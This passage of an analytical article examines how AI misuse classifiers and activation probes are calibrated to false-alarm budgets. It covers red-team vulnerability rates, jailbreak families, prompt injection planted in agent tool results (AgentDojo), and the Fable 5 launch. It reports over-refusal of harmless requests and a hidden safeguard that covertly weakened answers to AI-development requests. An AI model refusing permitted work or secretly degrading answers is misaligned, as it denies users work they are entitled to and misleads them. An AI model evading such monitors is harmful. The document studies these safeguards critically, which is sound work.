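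In the final system, a probe inside the monitored model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, replaced the first stage. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system based its decision on a weighted average of the two raw scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score.

| System | Refusals in production | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | 95% interval |
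|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Cascade with a probe | 0.050% | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals follow from the counts if the attempts are independent, which they are not, so the true uncertainty is larger.

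Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% for its original classifiers to 0.05%, but the two figures are not closely comparable. The 0.38% was an increase in refusals of about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000, which Anthropic said at the time was not statistically significant. The 0.05% is the share of queries that would have been refused in a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic, measured in a shadow deployment, where a classifier scores real exchanges without acting on them. A conversation can contain many queries, so the same classifier would have a higher refusal rate per conversation than per query.

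The table gives a fairer comparison. The system with separate classifiers was the researchers' own version of the earlier design, and it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The final system refused about a third less, though more than either of the two systems in between. Its clearest improvement was that it used less computation.

The first three systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic, although their budget on WildChat was 0.1%. Anthropic's users evidently send fewer requests that resemble weapons questions than WildChat users did, or send them in a different form. Users benefit from the lower refusal rate, but it also means the developer could have lowered the thresholds to catch more attacks and still refused no more than 0.1% of real traffic.

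A shared budget also lets researchers compare classifiers on stored attacks. Cunningham and colleagues set several classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat and ran them on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had kept out of the training data. The best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly as few as a classifier that needs much more compute. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, even though its false-alarm rate on general traffic was the same.

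### Flag rates and false-alarm rates

Developers usually measure a budget on traffic that nobody has labelled, so what they observe is the flag rate:

flag rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate.

The flag rate and the false alarm rate are close when misuse is rare, as they were for classifier B, but diverge as misuse becomes more common. If one exchange in 2,000 were harmful, a perfect classifier would flag 0.05% of traffic with no false alarms. If misuse rose further, a developer who insisted on a flag rate of 0.05% would have to let attacks through. To avoid this, the developer can have people read a random sample of flagged exchanges, estimate how many flags were correct, and subtract those from the total.

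### Why attackers have no fixed miss rate

Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The exchange classifier had fewer than half as many of these vulnerabilities per thousand attempts as the separate classifiers. This points towards improvement, but the evidence is weaker than the rates suggest. If the two systems were equally strong, chance alone would produce a difference at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about one time in four. For the final system compared with the separate classifiers, the equivalent probability is about one in seven.

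The conditions also changed between tests, and the four systems guarded three different models. For the last two systems, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, and raised the largest reward to 35,000 dollars. These changes probably helped the attackers, so the later systems may be better than their rates suggest. However, expert red-teamers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks (strategies that work on most questions in a field) for the two-stage cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. No participant in the programme had found an attack on that system that answered all eight questions in nearly full detail.

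Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts differ from a miss rate, because attackers change what they send as they learn. Suppose someone fails 10,000 times and then finds a wording that works. The classifier has now missed about 0.01% of the attempts. With no change to the classifier, the miss rate rises to 1% if the attacker reuses the wording for 100 more requests, and to about 91% if 1,000 other people then use it 100 times each.

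Even for a fixed collection of attacks, recall depends on how many attacks of each type the collection contains. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that read a model's internal signals on twelve published families of jailbreaks. With a 5% false-alarm budget set on prompts from real users, one detector on the Llama-3 model caught 95.6% of the prompts in one family and 0.2% in another, although its AUROC was above 90% for both. The average recall over all twelve families was 74.2%, but an attacker who knew about the gap would use the family the detector almost always missed.

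The researchers also tried a 1% budget, at which no detector that reads internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although the highest average AUROC was 96.2%. These figures are probably optimistic because the tests used only published attacks that were not designed to evade the detectors. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) points out that controlling false positives does not by itself limit the share of unsafe inputs that a detector misses.

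### Gao's study of activation monitors

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, examined how well probes monitor tool-using AI agents under a false-alarm budget. The main experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the results tools return. Just after an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B received such a result, a probe read the agent's activations and predicted whether the agent would carry out the planted instruction.

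The agent tried each task up to ten times. Of the 82 test cases, 38 included at least one harmful attempt and 75 included at least one harmless attempt, with some including both. Gao set the thresholds on separate cases, aiming for at most 5% or 10% of cases to have a false alarm on any harmless attempt.

| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% budget | Caught, 5% budget | False alarms, 10% budget | Caught, 10% budget |
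|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text and related features | 78.6% | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Activations at the last token | 80.3% | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 | 20 of 38 |
| Both combined | 79.9% | 0 of 75 | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Activations averaged over the request | 92.2% for single attempts | 0 of 75 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 |

The monitor that averaged activations had an AUROC of 92% but caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% budget. With so few cases, its true recall could still be as high as about 9%. The other monitors caught more than half of the harmful cases at the 10% budget, but only because their false alarm rates, between 18.7% and 20.0%, far exceeded it. Gao calculates that a result as bad as 14 false alarms in 75 would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same population. The two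 sets evidently came from different populations, even though the agent and the benchmark were the same.

The contrast between 92% and zero is somewhat exaggerated, because the AUROC compares single attempts while the budget applies to whole cases. Each case gives up to ten chances of a false alarm, so the threshold has to be stricter. Gao leaves this monitor out of a chart of AUROC against recall because of this mismatch. The other three monitors have AUROCs of about 80%, measured on whole cases, and at the 5% budget they caught only one or two of the 38.

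The results were better in two other settings, where a probe that read the model's activations was combined with a text classifier. For detecting high-stakes conversations, the combination had an AUROC of 95.7% and a recall of 64.2% at the 5% budget. For predicting whether a model would refuse a request, it had an AUROC of 93.5% and a recall of 71.9%. The text classifiers alone had recalls of 37.8% and 61.3%, so adding the probes raised recall by 26.4 and 10.6 percentage points.

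Gao also trained a probe for the refusal task with a focus on ranking cases well where the false-alarm rate is below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 93.4% to 91.8%, but recall at the 10% budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the false-alarm rate fell. A developer choosing by AUROC would have picked the probe that does worse at that budget. This experiment was exploratory, and a version aimed at the 5% budget had lower recall.

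The study is small and has a single author. The AgentDojo experiment used one agent model and one kind of attack, and its 38 harmful cases were fewer than the minimum of 40 Gao had set in advance. At the 5% budget, all the harmful cases the monitor caught came from one of the four task groups. The study demonstrates well that a monitor can fail in this way, but it gives little idea of how often this happens.

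### How many harmless cases a budget needs

In a fourth setting, where the probe monitored an agent using business software in a web browser, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting a threshold. This was too few to support even a 10% budget, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao reports the result as an abstention because a false-alarm rate of zero would have made an inactive monitor look perfect.

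The minimum number of cases follows from a short argument. Suppose that a developer scores m harmless cases and puts the threshold at the highest of their scores, the most cautious choice that the sample allows. Now consider the score that exactly a share α of all harmless traffic exceeds. The threshold breaks the budget only if all m sampled cases happened to fall below that score. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − α)^m. To keep this chance at or below δ, the developer needs

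m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For a 5% budget at 95% confidence, α and δ are both 0.05, so at least 59 benign cases are needed. The same calculation gave the number of severe cases needed to check a recall floor.

A developer can also accept a weaker guarantee. The thresholds for fire detectors, for example, stay within their limit only on average over the possible calibration samples, so a particular threshold may well exceed it. For a false-alarm budget of α, this guarantee requires at least 1/α − 1 cases.

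| False-alarm budget | Cases needed, 95% confidence | Cases needed, on average only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 1,999 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 9,999 |

A few hundred prompts are too few to check the strict budgets that developers of misuse classifiers use. Even 5,000 conversations with no refusals would show only that the refusal rate is below about 0.06%. WildChat has about a million conversations, enough to check a budget of 0.1%.

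These numbers are the minimum for setting any threshold, and a developer who collects only the minimum will lose recall. With 5,990 harmless cases, the developer has to set the threshold at the highest score, and on average only 0.017% of harmless traffic will exceed it, a third of what the budget allows. With 20,000 cases, the developer can use the fifth-highest score, and the average rises to 0.025%. With 100,000, the developer can use the 39th-highest score, and the average rises to 0.039%. Gao's monitor for high-stakes conversations had a threshold based on a small sample of 69 harmless cases, and it raised false alarms on only 0.7% of test cases under a 5% budget.

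*Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (2021) calls choosing the threshold the subtle part of this approach, because the threshold has to keep false alarms under the cap with high probability without missing too many harmful cases. The choice of statistical method also matters. *Local Sparsity* gives a simple general formula for how far the false-alarm rate can exceed its target. Under that formula, limiting the excess to 0.05 percentage points at 95% confidence would require about 7.4 million harmless cases.

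The cases must also be independent, but cases from real traffic often aren't. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that requests come in long sessions and sudden spikes. If 100 people wrote 5,990 exchanges, the sample may reflect little more than their habits.

*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) measured the effect of such groups with artificial data. When the researchers split the examples from six groups at random between calibration and testing, certified thresholds exceeded their limit in at most 1% of trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, thresholds from the same methods exceeded it in 9% to 30% of trials. A developer should therefore keep all of a user's exchanges together when splitting the data, and count users as well as exchanges.

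### When the traffic or the model changes

A threshold that meets its false-alarm budget on one kind of harmless traffic can exceed it on another. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to give a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied them to prompts from real users. For one detector, the false-alarm rate on these prompts ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model it monitored. On WildChat, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain rates up to about 9%, but most combinations exceeded that too.

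The real users' prompts scored higher than the tidy instructions in Dolly. When the researchers reset the thresholds on prompts from real users, the same detector's false-alarm rate fell back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it caught fewer attacks. On Llama-2, its average recall fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The 96.5% recall had come with a false-alarm rate of about 24% on one set of real prompts, which was higher than intended.

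A new version of the monitored model can have a similar effect, because a probe reads the model's activations. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes on public models, set a 1% false-alarm budget, then replaced each model with a later release without changing the probe or threshold. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons, most of which replaced a base model with its chat version. In another nine, mostly between versions of chat models, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one.

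In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Recall also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, while AUROC changed by only 0.6 percentage points. In the one case where the false-alarm rate fell sharply, recall dropped from 73.8% to 36.5% and AUROC again barely changed. If an update raises every score by the same amount, harmful cases still rank above harmless ones as often as before, but many more cases of both kinds exceed the old threshold. A developer who checked only AUROC after such an update would miss the rise in false alarms.

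The repair takes little work and no new labels. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set the threshold again. In the first nine comparisons, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. They also tested a warning sign based only on the mean and spread of the scores on those prompts. Across many layers of the models, it detected about 92% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a rule based on AUROC. Their experiment assumes that a developer keeps the old threshold after an update, but they do not claim that any company does this.

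Changes in what users ask are harder to correct for, because stored prompts no longer represent current requests. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only when they are sufficiently confident, and it distinguishes two kinds of change. If familiar kinds of request become more or less common, a developer can reweight the old data, though the system may then have to leave many more requests unanswered. If similar requests now call for different decisions, reweighting doesn't help and the developer needs fresh labels. In one test, monitoring also reacted too slowly to protect requests the system had already handled.

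A developer can watch for a rise in false alarms by tracking the flag rate. At a rate of 0.05%, a million exchanges a day produce about 500 flags, and chance alone would rarely move the total by more than 50. A jump to 1,000 would be obvious within a day, but it could come from a wave of attacks or from a biology course starting a chapter on viruses. Raising the threshold would be the right response only if the course caused the jump, so someone has to read the flags before changing it.

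### Budgets or explicit costs

A budget's main advantage is that other people can check it. An auditor can send several thousand harmless prompts to a system and count the refusals, without using dangerous material or judging how much harm an attack would do. A developer can check the same budget on live traffic every day. Nobody can check a cost ratio this way. Budgets also suit organisations where separate teams handle product and safety, because the teams can agree on a refusal rate while disagreeing about the danger.

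The disadvantage is that an outsider can't tell from the budget how much the developer cares about a miss. Any cap implies a cost ratio, but the ratio depends on the base rate of misuse and on how much recall a higher cap would add. Two developers with the same 0.05% budget may weigh a miss very differently. If a new model can give much more dangerous help, a developer who keeps the old budget will treat a miss as no worse than before. Anthropic did not keep its old refusal rate for Fable 5.

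A fixed budget can also rule out a small increase in false alarms that would catch many more attacks. In one of Tehabsim and colleagues' tests on Llama-2, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 5.4% caught 11.4% of the attacks in one family. At a false-alarm rate of 7.6%, it caught all of them. If one exchange in 10,000 were an attack of this kind, lowering the threshold would be worthwhile for anyone who considers a miss at least as bad as about 250 false alarms. The jump was probably so steep because the 500 test prompts were variations on a single request. Still, a developer who looks only at recall within a 5% budget would not see the improvement.

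An overall budget also doesn't control who gets the false alarms. Suppose that 1% of all exchanges concern biology and that every false alarm falls on them. The developer could then report an overall false-alarm rate of 0.05% while 5% of biology questions went unanswered. Separate budgets for biology, chemistry and security work would prevent this, but each would need its own sample of several thousand harmless cases.

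The most sensible approach is probably to use a budget for daily operation and a cost ratio to set its size. The developer could publish recall at half the budget, the full budget and twice the budget, on a stated set of attacks, along with the cost ratios these figures imply for several base rates. Readers could then see how a stricter or looser budget would have changed recall.

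## How the response to a flag changes the cost of a mistake

A false-alarm budget counts the harmless exchanges that a classifier flags, but it leaves out how each flag affects the user. One user may get no answer, another a slightly weaker answer, and a third a good answer a day late. The cost of a false alarm is whatever a harmless user loses because of the response to the flag, so a developer who changes that response should also reconsider the threshold.

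A refusal takes away the whole value of the answer, while a fallback to another model takes away only the difference in value between the two models' answers. A delay may matter little to a student but a great deal to a security team in the middle of an attack, and it stops a malicious user only if someone uses the time to check the request. Human review takes up the reviewer's time as well as the user's, and it lets a stranger read a conversation that the user may have thought was private.

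### From refusal to fallback

Suppose again that a miss does as much harm as 180 wrongful refusals. The threshold is then 0.55%, and classifiers A and B from the invented example do equally well. Now suppose the developer replaces refusals with fallbacks, and a harmless user who gets the weaker model's answer loses a tenth as much as one who gets no answer. A miss now does as much harm as 1,800 false alarms, so the best threshold falls to 1/1,801, or about 0.056%. The developer should flag an exchange even if it is 99.9% likely to be harmless.

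A fallback may also prevent less harm than a refusal, because the weaker model might still help an attacker. If a share q of the harm remains after a fallback, Elkan's general formula gives

threshold = 0.1 / (0.1 + 180 × (1 − q)).

If 10% of the harm remains, the threshold is about 0.062%. It returns to 0.55% only if 90% remains. The table shows the total cost of a million exchanges, counting one wrongful refusal as one unit.

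| Response | Best threshold | Classifier B | Classifier A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.55% | 5,900 | 5,900 |
| Fallback, no harm remains | 0.056% | 5,450 | 1,400 |
| Fallback, a tenth of the harm remains | 0.062% | 6,710 | 3,110 |

Fallback helps A much more than B, because most of A's cost came from its 5,000 false alarms. With B, fallback is worse than refusal if a tenth of the harm remains, because about 12% of B's flags are correct and fallback lets some harm through on each of them.

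A developer can also combine the two responses. If a tenth of the harm remains after a fallback, the lowest-cost policy is to answer when the probability of harm is below 0.062%, fall back between 0.062% and 4.8%, and refuse above that. On Opus 5, Anthropic instead chooses the response by subject. Requests to write exploits may fall back to Opus 4.8, while attempts to extract the model's reasoning are blocked outright.

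One wrongful flag can affect more than one answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation stays on the weaker model after a fallback unless the user switches back. Even then, the original request may trigger the classifier again if it is still in the conversation. If each weaker answer costs a tenth as much as a refusal, ten weaker answers cost as much as one refusal, and the best threshold is back at 0.55%.

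### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5, with its deliberately broad biology classifier, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has extra safeguards but is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners. One reason for the caution was an exercise in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), in which six teams used Mythos 5 to design crop defences against a hypothetical engineered plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease outperformed all three teams that had one. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the model could make up for expertise the teams lacked, which an attacker might lack too.

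Anthropic could instead have held the model back until the classifier was more precise, which it estimated would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Withholding a model works like a classifier that flags everything, so it affects every user. The broad classifier mainly affected people with biology questions, who still got an answer from Opus 4.8.

Anthropic reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions, a figure based on early data that covers all of Fable 5's fallback safeguards. It is easy to confuse with the 0.05% of queries flagged in Cunningham and colleagues' study, which describes a narrower weapons classifier on traffic to an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Counting sessions instead of queries does not explain the gap, because if each query independently had a 0.05% chance of triggering the older classifier, a session would need about 100 queries to have a 5% chance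 of a flag.

The 5% limit covers all flags, right or wrong. If Anthropic's figure is right, the false-positive rate across all sessions therefore can't be above 5%, although Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, wrote that it might be above or below that figure. But the rate can be far higher for some users. Mike Famulare, who models infectious diseases at a research institute within the Gates Foundation, reported a fallback at the start of essentially every session, including one where he had typed only "hello!".

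Other users told Claburn's outlet or posted online that the classifiers had flagged the word "cancer" and a request to edit a security architect's résumé. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* recounts that a journalist who typed "What is protein?" also got the weaker model, though the same question worked a day or so later. In July, it-daily's report *False Positives* described fallbacks on routine programming tasks, such as a search for unused lines of code. Words like "unsafe" and "hook" in a project's files could be enough to trigger a fallback, though "unsafe" is an ordinary keyword in the Rust programming language. These complaints don't show how often the classifiers flagged harmless requests.

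Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company knew it would block some harmless requests at first but wanted to release the model as soon as it could, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

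### What benchmarks show about the cost of a fallback

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collects results from independent testers who encountered the same classifiers. These results give a rough measure of the cost of a fallback. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

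Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions as a fallback and once with every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback and 55.56% without it, so Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 37.6% of all the questions in its place. With fallback, 6.8% of answers were wrong, including any mistakes by Fable 5 itself. Even if all of those errors were Opus 4.8's and Fable 5 would have avoided them, fallback lost at most about 15% as many correct answers as refusal did. The invented figure of a tenth is plausible for exam questions, provided that the classifier flagged the same questions under both methods.

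The loss is probably larger on long tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of extended work by AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. If the two groups of tasks were equally hard, falling back to Opus 4.8 lost nearly a quarter of the value. However, the reported figures aren't quite consistent. The evaluators said the model refused about 35% of tasks, but the overall pass rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted only about 15%.

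The loss is also uneven, which an average doesn't show. Both models can explain what a protein is, so a fallback on that question does little more than annoy the user. But a virologist values Fable 5 for what Opus 4.8 can't do, and a fallback takes that away. The same gap between the models makes a fallback useful against an attacker. Choosing a much weaker fallback model therefore prevents more harm with each correct flag, but makes each false alarm on professional work worse.

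The cost also depends on how people reach the model. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request falls back automatically, but in the programming interface that developers use, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason. Until developers set up the fallback themselves, a false alarm is as bad for their users as a refusal. In the invented example, the best threshold would be 0.056% for the apps and 0.55% for these developers, so a single threshold can't suit both.

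Data retention is a drawback even for people whose requests the classifiers never flag. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to study new attacks and reduce false positives, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that it may keep data for up to two years if it flags a violation. Microsoft restricted internal use of the model because of this retention. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, declined to run its verified tests because it would have had to hand over its private questions. Raising the threshold would not remove this drawback, because Anthropic stores harmless traffic whether or not a classifier flags it.

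### Hidden and visible safeguards

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that weakened its answers without notifying users. It targeted requests for help developing the most advanced language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Anthropic feared that the model would speed up rival developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Anthropic could weaken an answer by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations or using a slightly retrained version. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original text, which put the share of traffic affected at about 0.03%, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

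Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging others. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, worried about people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

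Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they did in biology. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. The company said an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, and that it had chosen one to launch quickly "with very few false positives". It apologised and called the choice "the wrong tradeoff". A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers.

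The technical argument for withholding notices is sound but limited. Someone who sees a notice after each flag can reword a request until no notice appears, so the developer has to flag many similar wordings too. Without a notice, the attacker has to work out from the answer whether it is worse than it should be, which can be slow and expensive if the answer is a plan for training a large model.

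A hidden false alarm does more harm than a visible one. A user who doesn't know about a fallback may build on a deliberately weakened answer, when they could otherwise have rephrased the question, used another product or treated the answer with caution. Users also can't report errors they can't see, and Anthropic relies partly on such reports to improve its classifiers.

Secrecy also affects users whose requests the classifier lets through, because they cannot be sure that their answers are intact. In the cost table from earlier, a correct decision on a harmless case would then have a cost above zero. If 0.03% of traffic triggers the safeguard, that is 300 exchanges in a million. Suppose that doubt costs a thousandth as much as a refusal in each of the other exchanges. The total cost of doubt would equal about 1,000 refusals, more than if Anthropic had refused all 300 outright. The figure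 for doubt is invented, but even a small cost per user can outweigh the savings from a narrower classifier.

Making the safeguard visible addressed the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's complaint about who may use the best model for AI research. Willison welcomed the change and said it would be much better to drop this category of refusals, but Anthropic kept it. The company has not published false-positive rates from before and after the change, so outsiders cannot check how many false positives visibility added.

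### The August revision and later changes

The revised biology classifier of August 2026 let Fable 5 answer many more everyday questions, such as what a lab result or a symptom means. Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company about the new rules, then retrained the classifier on data based on those rules. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. The fallback model was now Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, so each remaining false alarm was probably less harmful.

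The launch post doesn't give the miss rate either, and it can't be inferred from the 85% drop in biology fallbacks. Suppose the old classifier produced 1,000 biology fallbacks, 5 of them on harmful requests, and the new one produces 150. Those 150 could include all five harmful requests or none of them. Anthropic presumably has the relevant numbers, since it checked the new version on harmful and dual-use content. It attributes the improvement both to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless requests from dual-use ones and to a boundary that lets more requests through. Better discrimination can reduce false alarms without adding misses, but letting more requests through usually adds some.

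The 85% reduction is also less valuable than it sounds because each wrongful fallback does little harm. At the invented costs, avoiding 850 wrongful fallbacks lowers the total cost by 85 units, and one additional miss raises it by 180, so the revision would be a mistake if it let through even one more harmful request for every 850 fallbacks it removed. If users stay on the weaker model for ten answers after each flag, however, the reduction in cost rises to 850 units, and the revision is worthwhile unless it adds five or more misses.

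Anthropic published more evidence at launch about misses in cybersecurity. Fable 5 complied with none of an outside tester's harmful single-turn requests, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreaks. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. These results are useful evidence about the safeguards, but they don't give a precise miss rate because the launch post doesn't include the number of requests the tester tried.

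In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. Anthropic said its classifiers would still block some harmless uses, though users could now search source code for vulnerabilities. The wider margin fits the threshold rule, since a more capable model makes each miss more harmful.

As of September 2026, Anthropic also charges users for requests that its biology, distillation or frontier-development classifiers stop before any output appears. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. It makes probing the classifiers more expensive, but it also makes honest users pay for false alarms. Anthropic limits the charge to these three categories because it says their false-positive rates are the lowest, though it doesn't publish the rates. If the ranking is right, the visible safeguard for frontier development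 now raises relatively few false alarms, even if it raised more just after the change in June.

Opus 5.5, also released in September, has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's and falls back to Opus 5. Opus 5 has no such fallback because Anthropic considers it less capable of the long research projects that could lead to serious harm. A toxicologist whose question triggers a fallback on Opus 5.5 can therefore ask Opus 5 directly and get much the same answer.

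## Directing limited human review

A human reviewer can release a harmless request that a classifier stopped, or catch a harmful one that the classifier was unsure about. But if a team can read only k cases a day, k determines the threshold, however bad a miss would be. The developer ranks the day's exchanges by score and sends the top k to the team. If a million exchanges arrive in one day, classifier A from the invented example flags about 5,095 and B about 570. At five minutes per review, A needs about 53 reviewers working eight-hour shifts and B needs about six.

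Teams that defend computer networks have long worked under this limit. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) cites earlier research in which large organisations faced up to 232 security incidents a day and never resolved 51% of them. Most alerts are also false. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement at one large organisation, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. The invented traffic has the same base rate by coincidence.

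### What a team finds in k reviews

Two measures describe a ranking at a fixed capacity:

precision at k = harmful cases among the k reviewed / k

recall at k = harmful cases among the k reviewed / all harmful cases.

If the team can read 570 exchanges, it can read everything B flags. It finds 70 harmful exchanges, so precision at k is about 12% and recall at k is 70%. If A returns only a yes or a no, the team must pick 570 of A's 5,095 flags at random and finds about 11 harmful exchanges, so A's higher recall doesn't help a team this small. If A also returns scores, and is the same classifier as B with a lower threshold, the team can read the 570 highest-scoring exchanges and find the same 70.

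When k exceeds the number of harmful cases, even a perfect ranking has a precision at k below 100%. Here the maximum is 17.5%, because there are only 100 harmful exchanges to find. The reviewers' verdicts are enough to calculate precision at k, but not recall at k.

Both measures rank classifiers in the same order when k is fixed, as noted earlier, but neither is enough if some misses are much worse than others. The team then needs a weighted version:

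severity-weighted recall at k = weight of the harmful cases reviewed / weight of all harmful cases.

The 100 harmful exchanges in the earlier severity example had a total weight of 460. The table compares two hypothetical rankings of that traffic, both with k = 570.

| Harmful exchanges found | Ranked by probability | Ranked by probability × severity |
|---|---|---|
| Low severity (weight 1) | 60 of 80 | 25 of 80 |
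| Medium severity (weight 10) | 9 of 18 | 13 of 18 |
| Severe (weight 100) | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Recall at k | 70% | 40% |
| Severity-weighted recall at k | 54% | 77% |

The last case the team reads also shows how much the developer is willing to pay to prevent a miss. Suppose review costs $1 a minute, and the last case takes five minutes and has a 1% chance of being harmful. If review always prevents the harm, the developer pays $500 for each miss prevented at that point in the list. Stopping there makes sense if a miss costs about $500. If the developer believes a miss costs $10,000, the team is too small, because it should be reading cases with probabilities down to 0.05%.

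### Which case to read first

Cases also take different amounts of time. A team that wants to prevent as much harm as possible in a day should order them by

priority = probability of harm × severity × chance that review prevents the harm / review time.

The numerator is the harm a review is expected to prevent, so the priority is expected harm prevented per minute. If a team reads a low-priority case and leaves a higher-priority one unread, it could prevent more harm by spending those minutes on the second case instead. No such improvement remains only if the team reviews cases in order of priority.

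The table shows two made-up cases, assuming that review always prevents the harm.

| | Probability of harm | Severity | Review time | Harm prevented per case | Harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long case | 2% | 100 | 20 minutes | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| Short case | 30% | 1 | 2 minutes | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The long case looks almost seven times as important as a short one, but in the same 20 minutes a reviewer could read ten short cases and prevent 3.0 units of harm instead of 2.0. The order depends on the severity weight, which is uncertain. If the long case had a severity of more than 150, it would come first both per case and per minute of review.

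The chance of preventing harm depends on when the review happens. If the system holds a request until someone has read it, the reviewer can stop the answer. If the model has already answered, the reviewer can only prevent later harm, for example by closing the account. When two requests are equally likely to be harmful and the potential harm is equally severe, reviewers should therefore usually read the held one first.

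The per-minute rule can fail at the end of a shift. With 20 minutes left and one case of each kind, a reviewer following the rule takes the short case, and the remaining 18 minutes are too few for the long one. The loss is never more than the value of one case, so it matters little over a full day. Deadlines are a more serious problem. If the long case needs a decision within 20 minutes and the short ones can wait, the reviewer should start with the long one. The rule also doesn't apply where policy requires a person to read every case of a certain severity, or every case before a police referral. The developer then has to set aside time for those cases and use the rule for the rest.

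Review times are hard to predict. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, assume that every security alert takes equally long to review, and say they know of no accepted model for estimating the time. Assuming equal times would put the long case first, so a developer who doesn't estimate review times may review cases in a different order.

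### How well rankings work in security

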